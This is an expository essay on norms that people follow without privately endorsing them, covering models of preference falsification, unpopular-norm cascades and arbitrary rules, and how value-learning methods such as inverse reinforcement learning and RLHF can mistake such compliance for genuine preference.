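# Norms People Follow Without Endorsing Them, and the Inference of Human Values from Behaviour

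## What it means to follow a norm without endorsing it, and how machines learn values from behaviour

People often follow norms they do not endorse. An office worker who dislikes ties wears one every working day because his colleagues do and his manager expects it. An observer who knows only what he wears concludes that he likes ties. Social scientists have studied this gap between conduct and private opinion for about a century. It is now also a problem in artificial intelligence (AI), because engineers build systems that infer people's values from their behaviour, and these systems can make the same mistake as the observer.

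A norm is a standard of conduct shared by a group and sustained by what its members expect one another to do and approve of. Compliance means acting as the norm requires, for whatever reason. Endorsement means personally approving of the norm, apart from how others would react to a breach. The tie wearer complies with the dress code without endorsing it. Internalisation means coming to follow a norm even when nobody watches or punishes. A man who had internalised the dress code would wear a tie even when working alone in the building.

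### Bicchieri's account of a social norm

Much of the current literature builds on the work of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she defines a social norm through the beliefs and preferences of the people who follow it. Let R be a rule of behaviour, and let S be a type of situation in which people's interests partly conflict but all could gain from cooperating. R is a social norm in a population P if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions:

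- Contingency: each of these people knows that R exists and applies in S.
- Conditional preference: each of them prefers to conform to R in S, provided that she believes (a) that a sufficiently large part of P conforms to R, and (b) that a sufficiently large part of P expects her to conform.

Beliefs of type (a) are empirical expectations, and those of type (b) are normative expectations. For some people, these two kinds of belief together are enough. Others must also believe that the people who expect them to conform want them to do so and may punish or reward them.

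On this definition, a norm exists when enough people have the conditional preference, and a population follows it when enough of them also believe that the conditions are met. A norm can therefore shape conduct without anyone visibly obeying it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported in 1972 that the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people, hunted alone and mended leaking roofs at night to avoid the duties to share food and return favours. Someone who recorded only their movements might have concluded that they liked being alone.

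Neither condition requires a person to approve of R. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes a conditional preference for conforming to a norm from a preference for what the norm stands for. She predicts that when people's own views of what one ought to do conflict with their beliefs about what others think, they will act on their beliefs about others. She cites work in social psychology showing that personal convictions often fail to correlate with behaviour, while perceived group convictions regularly do.

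People can take the same action for different reasons, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, and a narrowly self-interested player does best by defecting whatever the other does. On Bicchieri's account, if a norm of cooperation exists and a player expects others to follow it, she ranks mutual cooperation highest and mutual defection second, so her best choice is to do whatever she expects the other player to do. A benevolent player, who cares about the other's welfare, has the same two outcomes at the top of her ranking. Both players would cooperate with a cooperator, so that choice doesn't distinguish them. Bicchieri suggests making them choose between the two remaining outcomes, defecting against a cooperator or cooperating with a defector. If she would lose only a little by it, the benevolent player would rather cooperate with a defector, while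 someone who cooperates only because of the norm has no reason to accept that loss.

Internalisation can produce steady private compliance without approval. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that socialisation, beginning in the family, gives people lasting dispositions to conform to their society's norms. Bicchieri objects that norms so deeply rooted should change slowly, whereas norms about smoking and sex have changed fast. She prefers a cognitive account, in which people learn norms as default rules, apply them without thinking in familiar situations, and drop them when they become too burdensome. For example, a man who wears a tie out of habit may never have considered whether he approves of wearing one.

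### Five reasons for complying without endorsing

The literature offers at least five reasons why someone might prefer to comply with a norm he does not approve of. These reasons differ in whether they would still lead him to comply when he is alone and nobody can find out what he did.

Fear of sanction is the most familiar reason for following a norm without endorsing it. The tie wearer expects a cold remark from his manager, or a worse review at the end of the year, if he stops wearing it. When fear also governs what people express, the result is preference falsification, in which people under perceived social pressure publicly express a preference they don't privately hold. The economist Timur Kuran modelled this as a trade-off between the reputation a person earns from a public stance and the satisfaction of being sincere, which people weigh differently (summarised in Ross and Wang, 2025,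 *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*). Without an audience, the stance has no effect on reputation. *The Rules We Live By* accordingly holds that compliance from fear falters under anonymity, as does compliance from a wish to please. But guilt may keep people complying when no one is watching, and Kuran also argued that people who keep voicing a false preference sometimes come to hold it.

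People in an office can keep wearing ties even if nearly all of them dislike ties, because nearly all of them believe that the others approve. This is pluralistic ignorance, a state in which many people wrongly believe that most others hold a view different from their own. Bicchieri traces it partly to how people explain conformity. They attribute their own to social pressure but mistake their colleagues' for conviction, as the observer does with the tie wearer.

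Ross and Wang complain that scholars have blurred pluralistic ignorance with preference falsification. Someone who conceals her opinion may be right about the punishment she would face. A student who drinks more than she would like, because she overestimates how much other students drink, may fear no punishment and simply want to be normal. Whether people with such a false belief also comply in private depends on their motive. If they fear disapproval, they should stop when nobody is watching. If they want to be normal in their own eyes, they may continue until somebody corrects the belief.

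Coordination gives people a reason to follow a rule they would not have chosen. Bicchieri describes two people who want to spend the day together, one of whom prefers opera and the other golf. Each would rather go along with the other's choice than spend the day alone. If they settle on golf, an observer who does not know about the companion would assume that the opera lover likes golf. The philosopher David Lewis (1969) analysed conventions as stable solutions to coordination problems that have more than one solution. This reason for complying depends on the presence of other people, even if they are not watching. A driver keeps to the right among strangers who will never identify him because he does not want to collide with them, and he would no longer have that reason on a road he knew to be empty.

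Conventions also show that whether a norm is arbitrary is a separate question from whether its followers endorse it. Which side of the road people drive on is arbitrary, since the other side would work as well, yet drivers may fully approve of having the rule and following it. Honour killing is the opposite case in Bicchieri's discussion. She doubts that such a code is just one of many interchangeable options, and she argues that its followers may obey mainly because of the sanctions, despite the terrible harm to themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes many surviving norms as inefficient and even widely unpopular, but this leaves open whether their content is arbitrary.

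Deference to others' supposed knowledge is different, because the person who defers has little opinion of his own to suppress. A new employee copies how older colleagues handle complaints, and may copy their ties too, because he assumes they know what clients like. Bicchieri also cites investors who bought internet stocks because people they knew were buying them and doing well. People who defer in this way treat others' conduct as information, which is as useful in private as in public, so their reason for copying persists when they are alone, as long as they think the others know better. The others may not know better, since when each person copies those before him, a long run of identical choices can rest on the judgement of the one or two people who chose first.

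People also follow rules out of respect for rules as such, even when nobody is watching. *Why people follow rules* (2025), by Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, reports an experiment designed to isolate this respect. Participants read that the rule was to wait for green, then moved a circle across a screen past a traffic light. More than half of them waited, even though waiting cost them money, jumping the light hurt nobody, and they acted anonymously and alone. Respect for rules is not the only explanation, however. Gächter and colleagues stress that a participant who is alone may still care about what most people would do or think proper. They therefore count as intrinsic respect only the rule-following that continues whatever a person believes others do or approve of, and a person can have this respect for a rule they think is pointless.

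Another motive on Bicchieri's list is closer to endorsement. Some people comply because they accept others' expectations as reasonable, and they think it fair to be reprimanded for a breach. She argues that norms that require some sacrifice can survive among anonymous strangers only if enough people have this motive. The tie wearer might be one of them, if he dislikes ties but thinks an employer may fairly ask him to wear one. A sound account of his values would then need to include both his dislike of ties and his opinion of the rule.

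### How machines learn values from behaviour

Value learning is the set of methods an AI system uses to infer what people value from their conduct, choices or judgements. The usual aim is to learn a reward function, which gives states or actions a numerical score that represents what someone wants. A programmer could in principle write this function by hand, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan observe in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) that this is often difficult. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the function from people instead.

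*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea behind these methods to the economic doctrine of revealed preference, which holds that a person's preferences can be derived from her choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies this doctrine to whole courses of action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total reward, whereas IRL starts from observed behaviour and searches for the reward function that best explains it. If a person regularly walks the long way home through a park, a reward function that gives a high score to being in the park explains her route better than one that counts only travel time.

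People are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs some allowance for error. The most common one is the Boltzmann-rational model, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics. It sets the probability that a person makes a choice c as

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

where U(c) is the utility of the choice to her (its expected utility, if the outcome is uncertain) and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To turn the right-hand side into a probability, one divides it by the sum of the same expression over all the available options. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity she always takes the option with the highest utility.

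Researchers have offered several justifications for the formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports one for a person who settles for options that are on average within a fixed margin of the best. Of all the distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the maximum entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest further assumptions. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another, in which a person starts out indifferent between her options and can put only a limited effort, given by β, into finding out which are good. It also mentions applications to how people bet and look at advertisements.

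Under the formula, the odds that the tie wearer chooses a tie over an open collar are exp(β[U(tie) − U(open collar)]). A learner that sees him in a tie far more often than not will infer that U(tie) is larger, and at any fixed β, the more regular his habit, the larger the gap it infers. The model allows for random slips, but an effective norm pushes his behaviour in the same direction day after day, so the learner will infer a strong preference from his compliance.

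Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models, uses people's judgements rather than the conduct that IRL uses. People compare two model outputs and pick the better one. Engineers fit a reward function to these picks, usually by applying the Boltzmann formula to each pair, so that a person is more likely to pick the output with the higher score. They then train the model to produce outputs that score well. A pick can reflect a norm as easily as an outfit can. A rater may mark down a crude joke because she dislikes it, or because she believes that a person in her position should. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current practice for treating judgements made by the standard of a particular norm as if they were a person's preferences all things considered.

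In Jeon and colleagues' formalism, demonstrating a task, comparing outcomes, pushing a robot away and switching it off can all count as choices that a person makes, often implicitly, in approximate pursuit of a reward. Every such method depends on its model of how people choose. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that if the Boltzmann-rational model cannot explain what people do even when the reward is known, no one can use it to recover the right reward from behaviour alone. They were concerned with people who systematically make worse choices than they could, but wearing the tie may be the right choice for the tie wearer, given his manager. A learner that recorded "prefers to wear a tie in this office, while these people expect it" would be correct. It would be wrong to drop the condition, infer that he likes ties, and buy him one for his holiday.

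Whether a learner can keep the condition depends on why people comply, what it can observe of their expectations, and whether it ever observes people's behaviour when those expectations change. The question is when people's conduct and judgements mislead a learner about what they want because they are complying with norms they do not endorse.

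## Models of how a norm most people oppose can survive

A learner that mistakes compliance for preference is most wrong about an unpopular norm, meaning one that most of the people who comply with it privately oppose. If everyone in an office dislikes ties, they could all stop wearing them tomorrow and be happier. Two formal models suggest why they might not. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, modelled how a public consensus that people privately reject can collapse almost overnight. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, modelled how a few fanatics can draw people who initially act on their real opinions into enforcing a norm they oppose.

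### Private preferences, public preferences and thresholds

In Kuran's model, a government and an opposition compete for support. Each person has a private preference x, the position he would take in a secret ballot, which lies between 0 (the government's programme) and 1 (the opposition's). He also has a public preference, the position he declares. For simplicity, everyone declares for one side or the other. One declaration hardly affects who governs, so each person ignores that effect and weighs his reputation against his integrity. Each side's supporters reward those who join them, for instance with camaraderie, and the reward grows with the side's share of public support. A person loses some integrity by declaring a view he does not hold, and the loss grows with the distance between what he says and what he thinks.

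Suppose he expects a share q of the public to back the opposition. He will back it too if

N(x) − N(1 − x) > f(1 − q) − F(q)

N(x) is the satisfaction he gets from his own sincerity if he declares for the opposition, and N(1 − x) is what he gets if he declares for the government. The reputational rewards are f(1 − q) for siding with the government and F(q) for siding with the opposition. The left-hand side is what he gains in integrity by opposing the government, and the right-hand side is what he loses in reputation. The loss shrinks as q rises, so if he ever changes sides, he does so at some level of q, which is his threshold. The idea comes from Granovetter (1978), who used the example of a riot, where people need different degrees of safety before they join and the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

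In a simple example, ten men in an office all wear ties and all dislike them. A man who stops wearing a tie loses 10 units of reputation if nobody else has stopped, 9 if one colleague has, 8 if two have, and so on. Two of the men value dressing as they please at 9.5 units, and the other eight value it at 8.5, 7.5, and so on down to 1.5. Each man's threshold is the number of colleagues who must stop before he will. The man who values it at 8.5 has a threshold of 2, and the two who value it most have thresholds of 1. Nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody stops first and all ten keep wearing ties.

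Then one of the two men keenest to stop wearing a tie accepts a job elsewhere. His manager's opinion now matters less to him, so the penalty for going first falls from 10 units to 9. His threshold drops from 1 to 0, and he takes off his tie. The other man with a threshold of 1 follows, then the man with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have taken off their ties.

| Thresholds of the ten men | Result |
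|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | All ten keep wearing ties |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | All ten stop |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | One stops, nine keep wearing ties |

Nobody's opinion of ties changed between the first row and the second. In the third row, the other keen man is slightly more cautious, and the man who is leaving is the only one who takes off his tie. Before anyone stopped wearing a tie, the office looked exactly like one where all ten men love ties.

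*Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) covers the case in which one person acts first, as in the second and third rows. It finds that small changes in the distribution of thresholds lead to very different outcomes, and that a cascade dies at the start if too few people have low thresholds. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) covers populations in which large cascades are rare. A cascade there needs enough people with low thresholds, and the thresholds must be spread so that new recruits are ready at every intermediate stage, because a gap at any stage stops it.

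Kuran also concluded that growing private discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot start one by itself, which makes it harder to infer opinion from conduct. In one of his examples, a fifth of the people privately want everything the opposition wants, yet everyone publicly supports the government, because each dissenter would lose too much by speaking out alone. If people came to expect that more than 15 per cent would back the opposition, support for it would grow until it was unanimous.

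The new unanimity need not be any more sincere than the old one. As the Shah of Iran's position weakened in 1978, many of his supporters went over to Ayatollah Khomeini's camp. According to Kuran, those with the strongest private preference for the Shah held out longest, because falsifying that preference was hardest for them. An observer who learned from the revolution that Iranians had been hiding their opinions could still misread what they declared afterwards.

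### Eastern Europe in 1989

The model appeared in April 1989. The Berlin Wall fell in November, and several communist governments in Eastern Europe collapsed in quick succession. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argued that East Europeans had hidden their dislike of these governments so well that everyone, including themselves, misjudged the chances of an uprising. As a result, governments that most people despised looked invincible. Once enough people lost their fear of speaking openly, opposition could grow very quickly, because each new protester made protest safer for the next.

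Secrecy helped keep people ignorant of one another's views. The Czechoslovak government conducted opinion research, but according to Kuran's notes, every issue of its official bulletin carried a reminder to researchers not to show it even to friends. If the results had been published, citizens might have learned how many others shared their discontent.

The theory explains why hardly anyone foresees a revolution, yet everyone can explain it afterwards. People hide their discontent until they can speak safely, so observers get no warning beforehand but have plenty of discontent to cite later. But nobody had measured East Europeans' thresholds in advance, so the model was fitted to an outcome that was already known. *Now out of Never* also predicts that revolutions will keep surprising the world, but this is weak evidence for preference falsification in particular, since any theory on which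 revolutions are hard to forecast would predict the same.

### Why people enforce a norm they oppose

Fear of a hostile public explains why people comply with an unpopular norm, but not why they would press others to comply with a norm they would like to see disappear. Centola and colleagues call this puzzle the emperor's dilemma, after Hans Christian Andersen's story in which a whole city praises an emperor's nonexistent clothes. They propose that people who comply to win approval worry that others will see through them, and that criticising those who break the norm is an easy way to look sincere. They cite psychological experiments in which people overestimated how well others could read their inner states. Punishing or criticising breaches of a norm that one privately opposes is called false enforcement. The model assumes that people do this, and experimenters have since tested whether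 they do.

The model is a computer simulation of 1,000 agents on a grid whose edges wrap round, so that each agent has eight neighbours. A few agents are true believers, who support the norm and always comply. The rest are disbelievers, who oppose it. Each agent has a strength of conviction S, which is 1 for the believers and somewhere between 0 and 0.38 for the disbelievers. At the start, everyone acts on their own opinion and nobody enforces anything. The agents then take turns in random order, and at each turn an agent goes through three steps:

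1. It observes how many of its neighbours comply, how many press others to comply, and how many press others to break the norm. It does not see what anyone privately believes.
2. It decides whether to comply. A disbeliever complies if the net pressure on it exceeds S. Net pressure is the share of neighbours enforcing the norm minus the share enforcing its breach.
3. It decides whether to enforce. Enforcing has an extra cost K, set at 0.125, which is the weight of one neighbour in eight. A disbeliever who has given in and complied will also enforce the norm if the net pressure exceeds S + K. An agent that acts on its own opinion enforces that opinion if S × W exceeds K, where W is the share of its neighbours who act against it.

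If three believers are side by side among disbelievers, each sees at least six of its eight neighbours breaking the norm. S × W is then at least 0.75, well above the cost of enforcing, so all three begin to enforce. A disbeliever next to all three now faces a pressure of 3/8, or 0.375. That is enough to make almost any disbeliever comply, and about two-thirds of them, those with a conviction below 0.25, enforce as well. Each new enforcer adds to the pressure on agents further out, who give way in turn. Soon the believers see so much compliance around them that they stop enforcing. Even if they left, the disbelievers would maintain the norm among themselves.

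### When the cascade happens and when it fails

If every agent can see every other, a small group of believers cannot get disbelievers to enforce the norm. Five believers in a population of 1,000 exert a pressure of about 0.005, and even a disbeliever with almost no conviction enforces only when the pressure exceeds 0.125. Universal enforcement would be stable in such a population, since nobody would gain by stopping alone, but the population cannot reach it if everyone starts by acting on their private beliefs.

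When agents see only their neighbours, whether a cascade starts depends on where the believers are. Centola and colleagues found that five believers scattered at random failed to start a cascade, while very small clusters of believers succeeded. Adding an equal number of disbelievers with unshakeable convictions did not stop the cascade. When agents' decisions were partly random, cascades could start without any believers, because a few wavering disbelievers happened to enforce the norm at the same time.

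Adding believers does not always increase compliance among disbelievers. In the fully connected population, believers could start a cascade once they made up about a third of the total. Beyond that point, their effect on disbelievers weakened, because believers who see mostly compliance stop enforcing the norm on the remaining dissenters. The same happened on the grid when believers were scattered, but not when they formed a solid block, because believers at the block's edge could always see deviants.

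Centola and colleagues also ran a version in which disbelievers who enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it. In the simulation, this internalisation destroyed the norm instead of making it more secure. By step 80, everyone except the original believers was enforcing. The agents with the weakest convictions converted first. They then stopped pressing others, because they no longer had anything to hide and their new belief was too weak to make them enforce out of conviction. Pressure on the remaining disbelievers fell, a reverse cascade began around step 560, and by step 600 two-thirds of the population refused to comply. In this model, heavy enforcement is a sign of low endorsement, the opposite of what an observer would naturally assume. The result depends on the assumption that only impostors feel a need to prove themselves. Modellers also still have to choose how private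 opinions change. *Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice* (2026) describes models that hold private opinions fixed and others in which they change at a different rate from expressed opinions. In its own model, each simulated voter revises both in turn.

Bridging ties, which connect distant parts of a network, hindered cascades in this model, although they usually help rumours and diseases spread. When Centola and colleagues replaced local ties with random ones, cascades became smaller and rarer above about 1 per cent random ties and disappeared above 10 per cent. False enforcement spreads only if an agent has several enforcing neighbours at once. On the regular grid, two agents who are not adjacent can have three neighbours in common, enough for a pressure of 0.375. After rewiring, they may have only one in common, and the resulting pressure of 0.125 can make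 a weak disbeliever comply but not enforce. Random ties also give each agent a more representative sample of the population, and so a better idea of how little support the norm has.

*Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models people who all know the truth about something but dislike disagreeing with others. Each changes position only if the change increases neither the social pressure they face nor their departure from the truth, yet the group can still settle on a falsehood. Networks that are well mixed but moderately sparse do most to help the truth prevail, which supports the point about mixing but also suggests that connecting everybody to everybody is not always best. No network guarantees agreement on the truth if nobody expresses it at the start.

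Real acquaintances, unlike simulated neighbours, confide in one another. Centola and colleagues mention a study by the sociologist James Kitts of five vegetarian cooperatives, where local interaction made members' ideas of group opinion more accurate because they told close friends about their lapses. A close-knit group can therefore hide or reveal private opinion, depending on whether its members talk honestly.

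Insincere people can spread a norm under other modelling rules too. *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* (Yu, Opp and Rauhut, 2014) describes a different simulation that also produced unpopular norms. Norms spread more effectively when agents pressed others to match their own public behaviour rather than their private preference.

### Herd behaviour, pluralistic ignorance and false enforcement

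Any of several mechanisms could explain why everyone in an office wears a tie. The behaviour looks the same under each mechanism while the norm holds, but the events that would end the norm differ.

| Mechanism | Why people comply | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Herd behaviour | They think others know better | Better information about the matter itself |
| Pluralistic ignorance | They wrongly think most others approve of the norm | Disclosure of private opinion |
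| False enforcement | Others who privately oppose the norm still punish breaches | An end to the sanctions |

If staff wear ties because they assume that older colleagues know what clients like, they are herding. They would have a reason to stop if a survey showed that clients don't care about ties, but not if a poll showed only that the older colleagues hate wearing them, since clients might still like ties.

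If instead each man believes that his colleagues approve of ties, he needs the poll of colleagues rather than the survey of clients. A single open breach of the norm may work as well, provided that nobody punishes it, as when the child in Andersen's story laughs at the naked emperor. For this reason, Centola and colleagues consider a consensus that rests on imaginary enforcement highly fragile.

Orzach (2024), in *Conformity Concerns*, models why telling people what their peers like can end conformity when telling them the facts does not. People in his model are unsure both of the facts, such as the health risks of drinking, and of their peers' tastes. They learn from one another's choices, and each wants to seem to have average tastes. As public knowledge grows, an unusual choice reveals more about the tastes of the person who makes it, so standing out becomes riskier. Eventually everyone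 may choose alike, and from then on nobody learns anything from anyone's choice. If the wish to conform is strong and beliefs about the facts are unrelated to beliefs about tastes, telling people the facts never breaks this uniformity. It makes standing out riskier still, because a person can no longer pass off an unusual choice as a different reading of the facts. Telling people what their peers like can break the uniformity when uncertainty about the facts is large. Orzach points to a 1998 experiment by Schroeder and Prentice, in which students who learned their peers' real attitudes to alcohol drank 40 per cent less than students who heard only about the health risks.

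False enforcement is more stable. Suppose every agent on the grid is enforcing the norm, and then one breaks it and urges others to do the same. Each of its neighbours still has seven enforcers around it, so the net pressure to enforce is (7 − 1)/8, or 0.75. Even the most stubborn disbeliever needs only 0.505 to keep enforcing, so none of the neighbours stops. Disclosing private beliefs would not help either, because the agents respond only to what their neighbours do. Real people might respond to disclosure, since they have little reason to prove their sincerity to others they know are also pretending. If the sanctions were lifted, the disbelievers would stop following the norm at once, but a remaining cluster of believers would see the new deviance and start the cascade again.

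Actual cases probably mix these mechanisms. In Kuran's model the rewards and punishments are real, but revealing how many people oppose a regime can still bring it down, because those who learn this expect more people to oppose it openly. This can happen only if enough people would join once they expect opposition of that size. In one of his examples, no change in expectations, however large, can start a revolution.

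### Possible and common are different claims

These models show that an unpopular norm can survive even when no tyrant imposes it, the group doesn't benefit from it and nobody is irrational. They also identify conditions that affect its survival, such as how much of the population people can see and whether the norm's few supporters live close together. They cannot show how often real norms meet those conditions, because the modellers chose the numbers. If Centola and colleagues had set the cost of enforcing at 0.4 instead of 0.125, the three believers in the illustration could not have turned any neighbour into an enforcer.

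*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) simulates groups using language models as the agents instead of hand-written rules of this kind. Groups of 20 agents received private beliefs that conflicted with a stated group norm, then held a discussion over several rounds. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, conformity ranged from 64 to 94 per cent, and cascades were rare. This shows that a false consensus can also hold among language-model agents. But the agents opposed the norm only because the researchers had assigned them that belief, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many people in a real group would stay silent.

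Centola and colleagues acknowledged that they knew of no empirical study that clearly favoured herding, imagined enforcement or real enforcement as the explanation of unpopular norms. They added that such a study would be hard to do, because if a norm's followers cannot tell true believers from impostors, a social scientist who lives among them may not be able to either.

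## Models of how arbitrary rules arise and what they do for a group

The models of unpopular norms take the content of the norm as given. They explain how an office could keep wearing ties that everyone dislikes, but they would explain a norm of wearing hats equally well. Other models address how a rule with arbitrary content can take hold and what it does for the people who follow it. A rule can be arbitrary because another rule would have served just as well, or because people could have managed without any rule on the matter.

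### Conventions

Traffic shows how a group can settle on one of two equally good rules. Suppose a driver thinks that a share p of oncoming drivers will keep to their right. He passes each one safely with probability p if he keeps right and 1 − p if he keeps left, so he should keep right whenever p is above one half. Everyone who reasons this way adds to the majority, so a slight accidental lead for one side can grow into a rule.

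David Lewis built this kind of arbitrariness into his 1969 definition of a convention. Roughly, a regularity R is a convention in a group if almost everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and wants each further person to conform as long as most people do. There must also be an alternative, R′, that they would have wanted each further person to follow if most people had been following R′ instead. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

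People who follow a convention in Lewis's sense want one another to keep to it, though they may wish the group had settled on a different one. Drivers, for example, don't want other drivers to switch sides of the road. Wearing ties in an office where everyone hates them is not a convention in this sense, because each man there would be glad to see a colleague leave his tie at home.

### Punishment can sustain almost any behaviour

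Most drivers keep to the same side as everyone else without being forced. Other rules ask people to do things they would rather not do, and groups often back these rules with punishment. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that this raises a new problem. The punisher bears the burden of punishing, while everyone benefits from the resulting cooperation, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. People punish anyway, and laboratory and field data suggest that they do so even in one-off encounters, according to Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*.

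The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson offered a solution in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). They considered people who follow a strategy they called moralistic, which means obeying the rule and punishing both those who break it and those who fail to punish rule-breakers.

A simplified version of the argument uses an office of n men. Wearing a tie costs each man c in discomfort. A cold remark costs its target p and the man who makes it k. All of them wear ties, and all of them are ready to make a cold remark to anyone who arrives without one or who lets a colleague's bare collar pass. Nobody gains by changing his conduct if

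(n − 1)p > c and (n − 2)p > k

A man who takes off his tie saves c but hears a remark from each of his n − 1 colleagues. If he keeps quiet when a colleague takes off his tie, he saves k, but everyone except the offender reproaches him for his silence. With ten men, p = 1, c = 5 and k = 1, the conditions become 9 > 5 and 8 > 1, so everyone keeps wearing a tie and enforcing the rule.

Neither condition includes a term for any benefit from wearing ties. In this example there is no benefit, and each man would be 5 units better off without the rule. The men could enforce a rule against ties just as firmly by aiming the same remarks at anyone who wore one. Boyd and Richerson's examples of what punishment might sustain were "wearing a tie, being kind to animals, or eating the brains of dead relatives", as Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) quote them in *Spurious normativity enhances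 learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

The argument shows how a rule can last once nearly everyone enforces it, but not how it got started. A lone enforcer in a tieless office would not persuade anyone to wear a tie, because his remark lowers a colleague's payoff by 1 and wearing a tie lowers it by 5. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, suggest how punishers might get past this stage. In their model, punishers signal that they are willing to act, and act only when enough others have signalled too.

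In Centola, Willer and Macy's simulation, people who opposed a norm enforced it to look sincere. In this model, people enforce a norm to avoid being punished themselves. Neither motive requires them to approve of the norm. An observer who sees everyone wear a tie and rebuke those who don't cannot tell from this whether ties benefit anyone.

### The Awá and their arrows

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, imagine an AI system that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. They draw on fieldwork by González-Ruibal, Hernando and Politis (2011). Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Each man makes arrows 1.4 to 1.7 metres long, to suit his height, and uses only dark feathers. He smokes every part over a grill and keeps the finished arrows warm in smoke unless they are bundled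 and stored in the rafters. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

A system using inverse reinforcement learning would look for the goal that best explains this work. If it inferred that the goal was to make arrows that fly well, it might keep the steps that help and drop the others. Smoking may harden and straighten the shaft, but smoking the feathers seems unnecessary. The Awá would object to the resulting arrows even though they worked.

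The best evidence that these practices are rules rather than just habits is how the Awá treated the one man who did not follow them. His arrows were 2.3 metres long and had brightly coloured feathers. Others mocked him, and he was the only man who did not socialise with the rest of the village. This is a single case, and he may have made strange arrows because he was already an outsider.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if one person's observance of it directly gives someone else a material benefit. A speed limit is an example, because a driver who keeps to it lowers other people's risk of an accident. They call a rule silly if observing it gives nobody else such a benefit. Someone who breaks a dress code by going out bareheaded may offend people but leaves nobody materially worse off.

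The word "silly" refers to a rule's material effect on others, not to how its followers feel about it. The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and fire and cooking with masculinity and divinity. These meanings are better evidence that the Awá care about the rules than the mockery is, since people also mock those who break norms they privately oppose. As with the rules of the road, the arbitrary content of a rule is not evidence that people don't endorse it. People may also follow a useful rule without endorsing it, as when a fisherman resents a catch limit that protects his village's livelihood.

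Outsiders can also mistake an important rule for a silly one. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the preprint of Köster and colleagues' study, gives the example of Latin American groups that add ash to the pot when they cook maize. The cooks generally can explain this only as tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease, but a machine that knew nothing about niacin might leave the ash out.

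### How silly rules can inform a group's members

Silly rules take effort to follow and enforce, so it is puzzling that groups keep so many. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that people use these rules to learn how reliably their group enforces its rules in general. Suppose a new employee wants to know whether his colleagues would stand up for him if somebody stole his ideas. Thefts are rare, and he doesn't want to find out by becoming a victim. But he can see every day whether anyone objects when a colleague comes to work without a tie. If the same people object to missing ties and to theft, he can judge from how they enforce the dress code whether they would stand up for him.

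In the formal model, each interaction involves two members of a group and an outsider, called a scofflaw, who may break a rule. One member, chosen at random, is the potential victim, and the other is the bystander. Some members are punishers, who always punish breaches when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. Punishers give up c before each interaction to signal their type. The scofflaw obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains R when the scofflaw obeys it and loses R when the scofflaw breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses.

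Members know the rules and the payoffs but not θ, the share of punishers in the group. The victim in an important interaction has an expected payoff of θR − (1 − θ)R = (2θ − 1)R, so if signalling is free, membership is worthwhile only when more than half the members are punishers. Each member starts with a belief equivalent to having already seen α punishers and β non-punishers. He estimates θ as α/(α + β) and updates the counts as he watches. Before every interaction, he can stay, or he can leave and receive a payoff of zero. If he leaves, he never returns, because he sees nothing afterwards that could change his mind.

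Let d, the density, be the share of interactions governed by silly rules. Silly interactions come on top of important ones and do not replace them, so at d = 0.9 ten interactions fit into the time that one would otherwise take. To keep the value of the important interactions the same, the model adjusts the discount factor γ, the weight a member gives to a payoff one interaction later, to

γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ)

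If γ is 0.9 without silly rules, for example, it becomes 0.99 at d = 0.9.

When signalling costs nothing, members benefit from more silly rules. As d approaches 1, a member can do as well as if he had known θ from the start. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then decides whether to stay. At d = 0.9999 he watches 100 interactions, of which an average of only 0.01 are important, so he gets a good estimate of θ at almost no risk.

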